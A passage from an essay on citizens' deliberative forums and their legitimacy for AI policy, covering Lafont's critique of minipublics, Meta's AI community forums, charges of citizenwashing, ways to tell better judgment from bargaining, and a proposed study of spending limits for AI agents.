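A settlement can be fair to Tom only if people with interests like his took part. Including them is harder than recruiting a representative sample of users, because an AI system also affects people who don't use it. For example, one proposal in Meta's 2023 forum was about using a chatbot for relationship help without the other person knowing, and that person has a stake in the rule even if she has never used a chatbot.

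Participants also need equal standing. Random seating and a limit on speaking time help them deal with one another as equals. In a company's minipublic, however, the most powerful party is the company, which neither joins the discussion nor votes but decides what happens afterwards.

The agenda matters for the same reason. If the company asks only how high the spending limit should be, someone who thinks agents shouldn't have access to bank accounts has no way to say so. And as in the earlier example of the free-spending agent, a company that controls the default outcome can extract concessions before anyone speaks. People who did not take part would have a better guarantee if the company left its product unchanged until the process ended.

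Tom also needs reasons that he can assess. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, holds that citizens must justify coercive policies to one another on grounds that everyone can reasonably accept. Unlike a report that 70 per cent of participants agreed, the claim that most people would notice a loss of 50 dollars is such a ground, because Tom can compare the claim with his own bank balance and object if it doesn't hold for him.

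Finally, the result has to affect the decision. A company that promises nothing can adopt the recommendations that cost it little, ignore the expensive ones, and truthfully say each time that it followed the public. This is especially unfair if the recommendations were a settlement. Suppose Ruth's side accepted automatic small payments in return for full refunds of mistaken ones. If the company adopts only the automatic payments, Ruth's side has made its concession without getting the refunds.

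Paris has gone further than most places in meeting this last condition. In July 2024 its city council adopted a bill on homelessness that came from the city's permanent citizens' assembly. In *Deliberative Approaches to Inclusive Governance*, by Barry, Chwalisz and colleagues, Claudia Chwalisz describes how members met politicians and civil servants three times and turned 43 ideas into 20 measures. The members approved the bill unanimously before the council debated it and voted. Parisians who had not taken part could still hold the councillors responsible at the next election. The drawback is that officials had a say in which ideas were kept.

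### Lafont's objection

People who want minipublics to make binding decisions usually argue that the members resemble the public and that deliberation improves the members' opinions. Lafont calls the first reason the mirror and the second the filter, and argues that supporters cannot use either to justify giving a minipublic power without giving up the other.

If we trust a minipublic because deliberation filters its members' opinions, it is unclear why they should resemble the public at all. Organisers could add foreigners with useful experience, or exclude people who are likely to be biased, as courts do when choosing juries. On complicated subjects, they might do better with experts than with laypeople who have had a few days' training. And if the public's unfiltered opinion deserves no special weight, it is hard to explain why everyone should vote in elections.

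If we instead trust the members because they are like us, opinion change weakens that reason. Members start out like the rest of the public, but the more they change their minds, the less their final answers match the opinions of people who did not take part. In Fishkin's own example, a 2011 deliberative poll on pensions in Japan, support for replacing the state scheme with individually invested funds fell from 69 to 29 per cent, while most of the public still favoured such funds. If the poll had been binding, it would have overruled that majority, even though its authority would have rested on its members being like the public.

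Lafont concludes that a binding minipublic would require everybody else to defer blindly. She has since defined the term more carefully, calling deference politically blind if you have no reason to expect the decision to match the one you would have made yourself with the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin defers in this way. Someone who knows nothing about a technical question can still leave it to somebody whose aims they share without deferring blindly. But if a minipublic splits 60 to 40, a person who did not take part has no more reason to think that the majority shares their values than that the minority does.

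Lafont thinks that citizens who defer to a minipublic do so blindly even if they believe it is likely to be right. She considers a citizen who has read Estlund and become convinced that majority voting tends to find correct answers. This citizen still defers blindly because a correct decision could go against everything she values. She also can't simply adopt the decision as her own. If a majority approves gene editing of human embryos, she can't tell what else to believe until she knows whether they approved it because editing is harmless or because its benefits outweigh its risks. Estlund would agree that she needn't adopt the majority's judgment, but he would add that she may still have a duty to comply. Lafont denies that she has this duty if the majority's support is the only ground for it.

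The objection is weaker when people know how opinions changed. In the Japanese poll, 69 per cent of participants started out in favour of private funds and at most 29 per cent stayed in favour, so at least 58 per cent of the initial supporters gave up their support. A supporter who did not take part, and who has no reason to think herself unusual, can infer that she would probably have done the same. This gives her a reason to expect alignment, and Lafont calls deference blind only when there is no such reason.

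The same calculation is much less informative for most of the AI results. In Meta's 2023 forum, American support for chatbots that use past conversations without telling the user fell from 43.7 to 34.0 per cent. At least 22 per cent of the original supporters must have given up their support, but up to 78 per cent could have kept it. A supporter at home can't tell whether she would have kept hers. She could make a better guess if the organisers published how people with different starting opinions and circumstances changed their minds. Even then, she would learn only how that briefing and weekend would have affected her opinion, which is of little use if the briefing was slanted.

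### What Fishkin and Landemore reply

Fishkin thinks the public would not have to follow a deliberative poll blindly, because when a poll changes many minds, the reasons are usually identifiable and people who did not take part can examine them. In Japan he believes participants turned against private funds because they didn't want to bear the investment risk in their own retirement.

He also points out that a government has to make a decision, and that its usual alternative to a minipublic is a conventional poll, which records what people think when they have hardly considered the matter. Most of the population takes part in neither. He asks which vote a court should follow if a jury voted both before and after the trial.

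The jury comparison is a good argument for listening to the second poll, but it doesn't show that the poll should bind anyone. Courts follow jury verdicts because the law makes them binding, and Lafont asks whether the law should give minipublics the same power. Even if a government treated the second poll as better information about the public, it might still have to persuade the public before acting on it.

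Fishkin's more ambitious reply is to let everyone deliberate. With the legal scholar Bruce Ackerman, he proposed a Deliberation Day, a national holiday on which the state would pay citizens to meet in local gatherings of about 500, divided into groups of a dozen. He now thinks automated moderators could make it affordable online. If nearly everyone took part, few people would have to defer to others. Until that happens, he regards the deliberative poll as a second-best solution. Lafont answers that a second-best solution should at least move towards the goal of self-government, and that letting a few decide while the rest follow moves away from it.

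Landemore would go further than Fishkin and replace elected representatives with randomly selected ones. Her argument from diversity answers Lafont's question of why a minipublic should contain ordinary people rather than experts. It doesn't explain why the panel should be limited to a country's own citizens, since including foreigners may make it more diverse. To explain that, Landemore needs a democratic premise about who is entitled to rule as well as a claim about good answers.

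A minipublic's result might be legitimate for people who did not take part if the public authorised the minipublic in advance and could later withdraw its consent. Lafont attributes a view like this to Mansbridge and rejects it. She says citizens who authorised a dictator wouldn't be governing themselves, even if they could later revoke the decision. The comparison is harsh, because a minipublic's members change each time, so no one holds power for long. But it does show that consenting to a procedure is different from controlling its results.

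Landemore has also argued that AI could bring far more people into deliberation, although they would no longer all share one conversation. Fewer people would then have to defer to deliberations they took no part in, but each participant would still have to accept conclusions from thousands of discussions she hadn't heard.

### Advice to the wider public

Lafont would keep minipublics and use them to inform public debate, in which people who did not take part can examine the arguments and make up their own minds. She says a minority can cite a minipublic's conclusions to challenge majority opinion, and the public can cite them against a government that ignores what most people want. She adds that on new or uncertain subjects, a minipublic can tell people in advance what is at stake.

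Lafont's example of putting pressure on a government is a 2015 deliberative poll on budget priorities in Ulaanbaatar, Mongolia. According to her account, quoted in Equality by Lot's *Lafont Proposes Institutionalized, Advisory Mini-publics* (2024), participants consistently ranked better heating for schools and kindergartens first among thirteen projects. Deliberation was valuable here partly because it didn't change the public's priority, and officials could no longer dismiss that priority as ignorant.

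AI fits the third use better, since many people have no settled opinion about it. A minipublic could help Tom by explaining why its members came to favour a spending limit and what the remaining opponents said. Minority reports and individual objections, like those the Belgian panel published, would be more useful to him than a percentage.

However, an advisory minipublic needs people to hear its advice. Bächtiger and Goldberg, in *Towards a More Robust, but Limited and Contingent Defence of the Political*, worry that partisan media and polarised politics will drown it out. They propose that some citizens could treat a recommendation as trustworthy without studying everything behind it. As Lafont describes their proposal, a citizen could skip further study if the minipublic confirmed what she already thought, but should look more closely if it contradicted her, if she was undecided, or if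 the minipublic was nearly evenly split.

Lafont finds this sensible but doubts that it involves any blind deference. She objects to people with no opinion adopting a recommendation simply because a majority of the minipublic supports it. In her example, such people raise support for a policy from 65 to 80 per cent. The policy's opponents would then face what looks like an overwhelming majority, although many people in it had never considered the issue. A company could create the same impression by publicising its own forum and then reporting that public support for a rule had risen.

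Lafont and Fishkin are closer in practice than their theories suggest. Fishkin is content for polls to advise elected authorities without binding them. Lafont accepts some power for minipublics, such as screening citizens' proposals before parliament considers them, but she objects to power that bypasses the citizenry. A company's forum can bypass the citizenry even if it only advises, because the executives it advises are people the public didn't elect and can't remove.

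### How people who lose or stay away judge the result

Participants usually like minipublics. Siu reports, in the collection by Barry and colleagues, that in a 2021 deliberative poll on Canadian foreign policy with 444 participants, the share who thought Canadian democracy worked well rose from 69 to 80 per cent. After Meta's metaverse forum, 82 per cent of participants recommended the format as a way for the company to make decisions. These figures are weak evidence of what Tom would think, because he did not take part in the conversation or receive the attention that participants did.

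The political scientists James Pow, Lisa van Dijk and Sofie Marien surveyed people who had not taken part. According to Lafont, respondents were significantly more likely to accept a citizens' assembly's outcome if they saw its members as people like themselves, even after the researchers accounted for whether respondents liked the outcome. This suggests that a minipublic's result can gain some acceptance among people who dislike it. But both likeness and acceptance are the respondents' own judgments, so accepting a result could also lead people to see the members as more like themselves.

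Lafont notices that "like me" meant more than one thing in the survey. When respondents were asked in general whether members were like them, they were comparing members with politicians, so it mattered that members were ordinary citizens. But respondents also wanted enough members who shared the trait relevant to the issue, as well as members from the opposing camp. Lafont takes this as evidence that people want their side represented and don't trust just any fellow citizen. If she is right, Tom will want to know whether the forum on AI agents included people who distrust those agents, and a mix of ages and sexes that matches the population won't reassure him.

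*AI and Collective Decisions* (Fulay, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on losers' consent, the willingness of people on the losing side to accept a decision as legitimate. The researchers recruited 181 Americans online and asked them to vote on three proposals: raising the federal minimum wage to 30 dollars an hour, using race and gender in hiring decisions to combat inequality, and giving strong priority to domestic applicants over foreign ones. The website told participants that the decision had gone against them, regardless of how they voted.

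About half the participants had first spent 45 minutes talking to an AI interviewer about their lives and opinions. About half, chosen separately, saw a display of people who had done these interviews, arranged by how strongly a language model predicted they would support the proposal. Everyone who saw the display had to open three profiles, one each with low, medium and high predicted support, and could hear those people describe their experiences in their own voices.

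The table gives the display's effect, in standard deviations, on people who had not been interviewed. An effect of 0.71 would move someone from the middle of the comparison group to above about three-quarters of it.

| Outcome | Effect of the display | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding how the decision came about | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| Trust in the decision | 0.71 | below 0.001 |
| Willingness to abide by it | 0.34 | 0.06 |
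| Feeling that one's own input mattered | 0.29 | 0.06 |
| Change in support for the policy | 0.10 | 0.32 |

People trusted unwelcome decisions more after hearing from others, but their support for the policies barely changed. This resembles the case in which Ruth loses a vote and still disagrees but approves of the procedure. The effect on willingness to abide by the decision, the measure closest to consent, was less certain and about half as large as the effect on trust.

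The interview made people feel more heard, but it seems to have reduced the display's effect on trust by an estimated 0.53, leaving an effect of only 0.18 for those who had done both. Fulay and colleagues suggest that the interviewed people felt more invested and so took defeat harder. If this also happens in minipublics, members who lose may find a decision harder to accept than people who did not take part.

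The researchers staged the decisions so that every participant lost, and selected profiles so that average support in the display matched the announced result. Supporters of the 30-dollar minimum wage saw profiles that, on average, leaned against it, and opponents saw profiles that leaned in favour. This was a reasonable way to study losing, but it means that the display raised people's trust in decisions that no majority had made. A company could do the same to its users by choosing which participants' stories to publish, and a survey would then show that users saw the decision as more legitimate.

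The experiment has other limits as a guide to minipublics. Participants didn't deliberate with one another, and the decisions had no consequences for them. Those in the barest condition learned almost nothing about the other voters, and Fulay and colleagues acknowledge that this may have been an artificially weak comparison. The results show that hearing people's reasons and experiences is better than hearing nothing, but not that Tom would accept an unwelcome rule more readily from a minipublic than from a company's ordinary policy team, or that he would react the same way if the convenor stood to profit from the rule.

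### Meta as convenor

Meta decides which countries its forums cover. Its three forums on AI took place in nine countries altogether, although its products are available in many more. Meta also looks for topics that are significant, difficult and broad enough to affect a whole category of products. Broad topics lead to general principles, not decisions about whether Meta should release a particular product. These principles are hard to enforce, because one such as "inform the user" could be met by a prominent warning or by a line in the terms of service.

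The news site Democracy Technologies observed the October 2023 forum and reported that Meta's generative AI and governance teams set the topics with Stanford. Canning Malkin, who studies agenda-setting in citizens' assemblies, told the site that governments limit deliberation before they even select participants. The site considers the problem even more complex when a private company convenes the deliberation.

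Meta's guiding questions show how this can happen without any obvious bias. In 2024 it asked how AI agents should "provide proactive, personalized experiences to users". Participants could and did ask for more control over what an agent remembers, but the question presupposed that agents should be proactive and personalised. The 2025 forum had a more open question about how people should use AI agents. It then had one about where users saw the most value in them, but no matching question about where they saw the most harm.

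Stanford has let others help set the agenda elsewhere. Before the Canadian poll on foreign policy, local chapters of the Canadian International Council, one of the organisations behind it, discussed the draft briefing and recommended changes. One policy proposal from these discussions went into the final materials. Meta could invite user groups or critics to do the same, though someone would still have to choose them.

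Meta made no prior agreement about what it would do with the 2023 results, according to Democracy Technologies, so it could ignore them all without breaking a promise. Some participants were unsure why Meta was consulting them. When the results came out, Meta's governance director Broxmeyer said in *Leading the Way in Governance Innovation With Community Forums on AI* that they complemented input from experts and others, and that Meta's teams were reviewing them because they could help plan future work.

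In 2020 Meta set up the Oversight Board, an outside body that rules on disputes over what users may post. Meta pledged to carry out these rulings unless doing so would break the law, though it treats the board's broader recommendations as advice. It has made no similar pledge for any part of a forum's results.

In its overview of the forums, updated in March 2026, Meta names one resulting change. It says the metaverse forum "played a direct role" in the addition of mute assist, automatic speech detection that creators can use in public virtual worlds. It names no product change from the three forums on AI. Meta says that its forums often address long-term questions, that results can influence many decisions over time, and that it will publish updates. It may have made other changes without announcing them, but people outside the company can't check them or credit Meta for them.

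Outsiders also depend on Meta's summaries. Broxmeyer wrote that deliberation changed participants' perspectives by as much as 20.5 per cent on some questions. The share of German participants who knew what it means for a chatbot to hallucinate rose by exactly 20.5 percentage points. If Broxmeyer's figure comes from this question, it measures learning a definition rather than a change of perspective. Readers can make such comparisons only because Stanford publishes the detailed results, which counts in the forums' favour.

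The technology researcher Ovadya, who had seen the metaverse forum from the inside, welcomed it in *Meta Ran a Giant Experiment in Governance. Now It's Turning to AI* as proof that democratic governance can work across borders. But he argued that to be truly democratic, the process would have to be more public and transparent and give participants more power and agency. More power for participants would not by itself answer Lafont's objection, since everyone else would have to follow more of the forum's decisions. More transparency would help on either view, because people outside the forum could assess the reasons for those decisions.

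Meta's head of governance insights, Kris Rose, told Democracy Technologies that doubts about the company's commitment were fair, and understandable when a new kind of convenor enters the field. He said the commitment was "very real" and that more diverse and democratic input could only improve Meta's products. Siu argues that deliberation can raise questions that internal teams miss and help companies build trust and legitimacy with users.

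These answers are persuasive if the alternative is a few employees deciding alone. A company learns more by hearing from people who have spent a weekend thinking about chatbots, even if it promises them nothing. But hearing from them doesn't give it a mandate. Siu herself opens her article, written after Meta had held two forums on AI, with news reports about Meta's internal AI guidelines, which she treats as a reminder that small groups still write such rules in private. She concludes that voluntary experiments aren't enough and that policymakers should create incentives for deliberation. Landemore, who advised OpenAI on a programme for democratic input in 2023, has said more bluntly that the companies' incentives conflict with the common good.

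### The charge of citizenwashing

Public bodies can also use a minipublic to make a decision look more democratic than it was. In *Citizenwashing EU Tech Policy*, Petit and Oleart (2026) make this charge about two panels whose sessions they observed. They use "citizenwashing" to mean creating the illusion of acting for a representative group of citizens without seriously considering what those citizens say.

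In 2023 the European Commission brought together 150 people from across the European Union and asked them what should guide the development of "desirable and fair virtual worlds". This wording ruled out asking whether the EU should develop them. One of the invited experts was a director at the carmaker Renault, and the organisers played the company's promotional video without a critical reply. Only one of the panel's 23 recommendations mentioned binding legislation, and only one mentioned penalties for companies.

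The other case is the Belgian panel on AI in 2024. The EU institutions had agreed on the AI Act two months before the panel first met. More than 40 experts contributed, mostly from universities, consultancies and industry, and Petit and Oleart note that trade unions and data rights campaigners were absent. The organisers also changed the experts for the final session because they thought participants had been too critical of AI.

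Nobody can say how much of the rise in panel members' trust in AI was due to the new experts. But an organiser who changes the evidence because opinion is moving in an unwelcome direction can't present the final opinion as what people think after hearing balanced information, even if the organiser sincerely believes that the earlier sessions were too negative.

Petit and Oleart are less convincing when they infer from the panels' conclusions that the process served large technology companies. They accept that agreement with existing policy is not a problem in itself, and participants may have favoured investment in AI before they arrived. Some of the Belgian messages, such as making polluters pay for AI's environmental costs, are also unlikely to please the industry. To show that the choice of experts shaped the outcome, the organisers would have had to run a similar panel with different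 experts. The evidence about how the organisers ran the panels is more direct and is enough to undermine a claim to speak for the public.

A convenor could meet part of both criticisms by giving up some discretion before it knows the results. Since 2017, Mongolian law has required parliament to hold a national deliberative poll before it amends the constitution. Parliament has held two and, after reviewing the findings, changed some sections of it. The law leaves the final decision with elected representatives, but they can't skip the consultation when they expect an unwelcome answer. Democracy Technologies suggests that a company could likewise commit to a specific response before a forum begins. It might promise to publish a decision on every proposal that wins majority support, with reasons for each refusal. Tom would still have had no say in the spending limit, but he would know what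 the participants had asked for and why the company did or didn't do it.

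## What evidence would tell better judgment from settlement

Tom could better judge the spending limit if he knew whether the participants had come to think it right or had only agreed to live with it. Researchers have several ways of measuring how deliberation affects people's opinions, but none was designed to answer this question. On most of them, a group that found a better answer would score about the same as a group that struck a bargain.

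### Knowledge and persistence

The simplest measure is the change in the share of factual questions that participants answer correctly. In *Deliberation, Single-Peakedness, and the Possibility of Meaningful Democracy*, List, Luskin and colleagues (2013) calculated this change for deliberative polls on subjects ranging from electricity in Texas to the British monarchy, and found an average rise of about 22 percentage points.

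People who are about to bargain have as much reason to learn the facts as people who are looking for the right rule. If Ruth learns that banks refund most mistaken purchases, she may conclude that small payments are harmless, or she may realise that she can give way on them without losing much. Either way, her score on the knowledge test rises by the same amount. A failure to learn would be more informative. If most of those who switched to the spending limit still had no idea what banks refund, learning about refunds can't be why they switched.

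Organisers also ask participants how much they think they learned. Knobloch and Gastil (2021) studied fifteen Citizens' Initiative Reviews in *How Deliberative Experiences Shape Subjective Outcomes*. In each review, 20 to 24 Americans spend several days examining a ballot measure and then write a statement about it for voters. Participants who found the process rigorous and respectful also tended to be satisfied and to feel that they had learned enough. Those views of the process were less strongly linked to opinion change. All these ratings came from the same people, so someone who enjoyed the week could have rated everything highly. Knobloch and Gastil also warn that participants may be poor judges of how thorough a discussion was, because they may not know what information was missing.

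Persistence seems a more promising test, since a real change of mind ought to outlast the event. To measure it, researchers repeat the questionnaire months later and subtract the change in a control group. Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024), in *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, did this for America in One Room, a deliberative poll that brought 523 registered voters to Dallas for a weekend in September 2019. They scored each participant from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative) on 26 proposals that sharply divided Republicans and Democrats. Over the weekend, the scores shifted to the right on the economy and to the left on immigration, the environment, health care and foreign policy. Ten months later, the scores had moved much of the way back, and the remaining shifts seemed to disappear after subtracting the change in the control group.

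Fishkin and colleagues reply that this doesn't matter for a public consultation, because the useful answer is the one people give while the arguments are fresh. That is fair if people changed back because they forgot the arguments. A participant who had good reasons in September may have forgotten them by July, after months of campaign news. But she may also have gone along with the others at her table and changed back once she was home among friends. Asking her in July to recall the main arguments would help distinguish these explanations. If she remembers them well and has still changed back, forgetting is a poor explanation.

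Lasting opinion change doesn't distinguish better judgment from settlement either, because people can keep to a bargain or hold a mistaken view for decades. The Dallas weekend had one large lasting effect, though on candidate preference rather than policy opinions. A year later, participants preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump by 28.2 percentage points, compared with 3.8 in the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute the difference to greater political engagement, which is compatible with almost any account of what happened in the discussions.

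### Agreeing on what the disagreement is about

List and colleagues mainly asked whether deliberation gives a group's preferences more structure. Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be arranged in a line so that everyone has a favourite and likes the options on either side less the further they are from it. For example, the options might be, in order, an AI agent that acts freely, one that asks first above a limit, and one that always asks first. Someone whose favourite is "always ask" should then prefer the limit to "act freely". A person who ranks the limit last doesn't fit this order.

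Not everyone will fit, so List and colleagues measure how close a group comes:

S = (people whose rankings fit the best available line) ÷ (everyone in the group)

If 80 of 100 participants fit, S is 0.8. When S is 1 and the number of participants is odd, the favourite option of the person in the middle of the line beats each other option in a head-to-head majority vote. Without this structure, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

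Across thirteen issues in nine polls, S rose by an average of 0.101. The largest increase, from 0.515 to 0.803, was on how towns around New Haven, Connecticut, should share property-tax revenue. S hardly changed on three issues that had already received a lot of publicity. Agreement about the best option rose on only four of the thirteen issues, so participants were mostly coming to agree about what was in dispute, not about how to resolve it.

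This could be a sign of better understanding. On the ten issues with usable knowledge questions, S rose by 0.147 among the participants who ended up knowing more and by 0.052 among the rest. List and colleagues take this as evidence against the explanation that participants were copying the rankings of politicians they identified with. This evidence isn't decisive, because well-informed people may also know more about what those politicians think.

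Even if the participants understood the options better, a shared line from "act freely" to "always ask" is as useful for haggling as for finding the truth, because it lets both sides see what moving towards each other would mean. List and colleagues describe the middle person's favourite as an attractive "compromise". List also points out that preferences can be single-peaked and polarised at once, with half the group at each end. A rise in S therefore helps anyone who has to count votes, but it is very weak evidence about whether the participants' moral views improved.

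### Matching reasons to choices

The Deliberative Reason Index, developed by Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023) in *How Deliberation Happens*, comes closer to distinguishing better judgment from settlement. It compares how far people agree about reasons with how far they agree about what to do.

Participants arrange about 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree", then rank a small set of options. For every pair of participants, the researchers calculate one correlation for the statements and one for the options. Correlations range from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If a pair's two correlations are equal, the pair agree exactly as much about what to do as about why. The researchers plot the two correlations against each other and measure the pair's distance from the diagonal, which is the gap between the correlations divided by √2. The smaller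 the average distance, the higher the index. Randomly generated answers give an index of about 0.

In a simplified example, Ruth and Dev rank four statements about AI agents in nearly the same order, with control over one's money near the top. Mia ranks them in the reverse of Ruth's order. But Dev and Mia start with the same ranking of the rules: act freely, then the limit, then always ask. Ruth starts with the reverse ranking.

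| Pair | Agreement on reasons | Agreement on rules at the start | After Dev changes his ranking | After Ruth and Mia also put the limit first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth and Dev | 0.8 | −1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Ruth and Mia | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Dev and Mia | −0.8 | 1 | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Average gap between reasons and rules | | 1.2 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

During the discussion, Dev notices that his ranking doesn't fit his concerns, so he moves the limit to the top and "act freely" to the bottom. The average gap falls from 1.2 to 0.2, so the index rises, even though each of the three now has a different favourite. Ruth and Mia then put the limit first as well, just to get an agreement. All three now favour the same rule, but the gap rises again to 1.0 because Ruth and Mia still disagree completely about the reasons.

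The index tends to fall when people write a compromise into their rankings, so a rise is some evidence that they didn't, but it doesn't show that their judgment improved. The index would have risen even more if Dev had kept his ranking and adopted Mia's reasons to justify it. A group could also get a perfect score after overlooking everyone with a tremor, as long as all its members did so consistently. Niemeyer and colleagues intend this limitation because they want a measure that involves no judgment about which conclusions are good.

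The index rose in 16 of the 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues studied, by about 0.11 on average. In their most dramatic case, it rose from −0.07 to 0.49 among twelve jurors in Queensland who considered what to do about a track through the Daintree rainforest. The researchers think that misleading claims by both environmentalists and developers had obscured how much the jurors already agreed about the underlying considerations. In a Swedish study with a control group, the index rose substantially in both groups that deliberated but not among the controls.

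Niemeyer and colleagues argue that conformity can't explain these increases, because people who copied each other's choices without sharing their reasons would lower the index. They admit that the index would rise if people copied both choices and reasons. They reply that pairs who still disagreed about both also became more consistent, which copying wouldn't produce, and that everyone answered in private. The first reply is stronger, because Neblo's students moved towards their group's decision even in private questionnaires.

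The index can also rise because of who leaves. In one forum on climate change, the most committed sceptics walked out once they saw that they wouldn't prevail, and the score then improved. A company that relied on the index alone might count a discussion as a success even though it had driven away the people who disagreed.

### How much a result should count

A finding supports one explanation over another only if it is more likely under that explanation. Suppose you start out thinking it equally likely that a change of opinion came from better judgment or from settlement. You then learn that participants' knowledge rose. If you expected this 70 per cent of the time under the judgment reading and 50 per cent of the time under the settlement reading, the probability of the judgment reading becomes:

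0.7 ÷ (0.7 + 0.5) ≈ 0.58

You have moved from 50 to 58 per cent. Suppose instead that the result had a probability of 80 per cent under the judgment reading and 20 per cent under the settlement reading:

0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2) = 0.80

These probabilities are invented, but the difference between them explains why a long report on a minipublic can contain little evidence on this question. It would take about four independent results like the first to match one like the second, and the usual results aren't independent. Participants who enjoyed the event may report learning more, feel more respected and recommend the format to others, so these three results are closer to one piece of evidence than to three.

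Leaving out an explanation can make a result look like stronger evidence than it is. Suppose better judgment, settlement and social conformity are equally likely at the start, and a result would occur 80 per cent of the time under better judgment, 20 per cent under settlement and 80 per cent under conformity. Observing that result raises the probability of better judgment from one third to 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.2 + 0.8), or about 44 per cent. If conformity were left out, the figure would be 80 per cent. A useful test has to separate better judgment from both conformity and settlement.

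### Tests on which the predictions differ

The table lists seven tests that could better distinguish between the explanations. Each prediction assumes that one explanation accounts for most of the change, although several will usually apply in a real group. The predictions for conformity cover only its simplest form, in which people drift towards the majority at their own discussion table.

| Test | Better judgment | Settlement | Social conformity | How the test could mislead |
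|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask separately "Which rule is right?" and "Which rule could you accept as fair?" | Answers about what is right change | Mainly answers about what is acceptable change | Both move towards the table's majority | People who have accepted a rule may start to call it right |
| Choose the default outcome at random | The rule people think right stays the same | The agreed rule favours whichever side the default suits | Little effect | People may mistake the default for expert advice |
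| Vary participants' personal stakes at random | Little effect | People with more to lose concede less | Little effect | Higher stakes may make people think harder or notice real harms |
| Withhold or add an argument | Relevant arguments move opinion and irrelevant ones don't | Little effect, unless the argument changes what a side needs | Opinion follows the number of people who repeat it | People can find a bad argument convincing, or think of the missing one themselves |
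| Compare private with public answers | The two match | People back the agreement in public but privately think another rule is better | Public answers are closer to the majority's | Pressure may have changed private opinions too |
| Run separate groups with different starting opinions | Groups end up closer to the same answer | Each group's agreement reflects its own balance of opinion | Each group moves towards its own initial majority | A slanted briefing can push every group the same way |
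| Allow or forbid trading across issues | Answers on each issue stay the same | People concede more when they can trade | Little effect | The issues may be connected on their merits |

The easiest change is to replace "Do you support a spending limit?" with two questions, which would remove its ambiguity. This works poorly alone, because Ruth could say the limit is right either after learning something or after giving in to her table. The random default helps with this, because a new default can give people a reason to bargain differently but no reason to think a different rule is right. If the default affects what they agree to, they were at least partly bargaining.

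Theory gives some support to the test with separate groups. List describes a model by Perote-Peña and Piggins in which one ranking of the options is correct and people can persuade those whose views are close enough to their own. Under the right conditions, a group in this model reaches the correct choice whatever the initial balance of opinion, as long as each possible ranking is held by at least one member. If people listen only to those who already nearly agree with them, the group may never reach it. Separate groups may therefore fail to agree even when the question has a correct answer.

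Comparing private and public answers does not easily separate settlement from conformity, since both can lead someone to support in public a rule she privately rejects. Someone who has compromised can usually say so in front of the others, because they know she gave something up, while someone hiding her opinion to fit in can't. Organisers could ask members to state their remaining objections openly before a vote, then compare these with what they write in private.

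All seven tests are better at showing whether people changed their view of what is right than whether the new view is better. Judging whether it is better requires a standard, and the argument test allows a modest one. If advisers who disagree about the rule agree beforehand that one consideration is relevant and another isn't, participants who respond only to the relevant one are judging better in at least that respect.

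### A study of one rule for AI agents

The Collective Intelligence Project (CIP), which works to bring public input into decisions about AI, has joined Stanford's Industry-Wide Forum. CIP's *Frontier AI Agents with collective input* asks how much leeway agents should have when they act for users, and how to trade off convenience against oversight. The spending limit is a manageable part of that question, and one study could combine several of the tests.

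Suppose organisers recruit 720 people and assign them at random to 80 groups of nine. That total is more than the 503 in the 2025 forum on agents and less than half the number in Meta's 2023 forum. Each participant will receive an AI agent with 50 dollars to spend over a month. Each group sets a price limit above which its members' agents must ask before paying. A limit of 0 means the agent always asks, and a limit of 50 means it never does.

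The event would run in this order:

1. Participants privately say which limit would be right for all users, which limits they could accept as fair, and how sure they are. They also sort a set of statements about the reasons.
2. They read a briefing and discuss the merits. Half the groups hear a recording of someone with a tremor describing what confirmation screens are like. The other half hear an equally long and vivid recording about an agent that has no bearing on the limit.
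3. They answer the private questions again.
4. The moderator announces that seven of the nine must agree on a limit for the group's agents, and draws the default by lot in front of them. In half the groups the agents will always ask if there is no agreement, and in the other half they will never ask.
5. The group negotiates. Members then answer the private questions a third time, and again three months later.

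Participants need to discuss the merits before anyone knows about the decision. Niemeyer and colleagues suspect that being close to power can make people reason less well, because they start acting strategically. They cite British Columbia's assembly on electoral reform, whose members came under pressure near the end to join a consensus that would carry more weight in the referendum. In the proposed study, participants have nothing to bargain over until the second questionnaire is complete.

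If people raise the limit they think is right more after hearing the recording about the tremor than after hearing the irrelevant one, they have responded to a relevant reason. If groups whose default is "never ask" agree on limits averaging 35 dollars, and those whose default is "always ask" agree on limits averaging 15, the default has strongly affected the outcome. Anyone who calls the result a fair settlement would then have to defend the default as well.

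The third questionnaire would show whether people adjust their convictions to fit the deal. They watched the moderator draw the default by lot, so they have no reason to treat it as advice. If those whose default was "never ask" now say that a higher limit is right, the draw has changed their moral opinions without giving them a moral reason. Conformity could cause this, or a wish to feel good about what they agreed to. If only their answers about acceptable limits differ, they have settled without persuading themselves that the settlement is right.

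Each comparison is between two sets of 40 groups. For private answers, that means 360 people on each side, equivalent to about 200 independent people if answers within a group are as alike as in the earlier calculation (a ρ of 0.1). If individuals' answers had a standard deviation of 15 dollars, the study would have about an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference of 4.20 dollars. For the negotiated limits, there is only one result per group, or 80 in all. If these had a standard deviation of 12 dollars, the difference would have to be about 7.50 dollars for the study to have the same chance of detecting it. The study could miss a small effect of the default, but an effect that small probably wouldn't matter much to the losing side.

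Adding tests of personal stakes and trading would divide the groups into cells too small to analyse, so those tests would need a separate study. The sums are also low, and people may concede more readily over 50 dollars of someone else's money than over their own bank accounts. A rule that suits nine people for a month may not suit millions of users. This study would show how participants arrived at a limit and whether they responded to a reason that both sides had accepted as relevant, but not that 20 dollars is the right limit.

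### What the published AI polls leave out

Deliberative polls aren't set up to vary these things. Niemeyer and colleagues note that they follow a uniform design, so researchers know little about how particular design features affect the results. Meta's 2023 forum on chatbots is an example. It had private answers, a control group and factual questions, which is more than most minipublics provide. But participants rated their support for each proposal, and a 7 could mean "this is right" or "I could live with this". Nobody chose a default at random or withheld an argument from some of the discussion groups, and participants had no agreement to negotiate and so nothing to trade. Those four rows of the table are empty, and the published results include no public answers to compare with the private ones.

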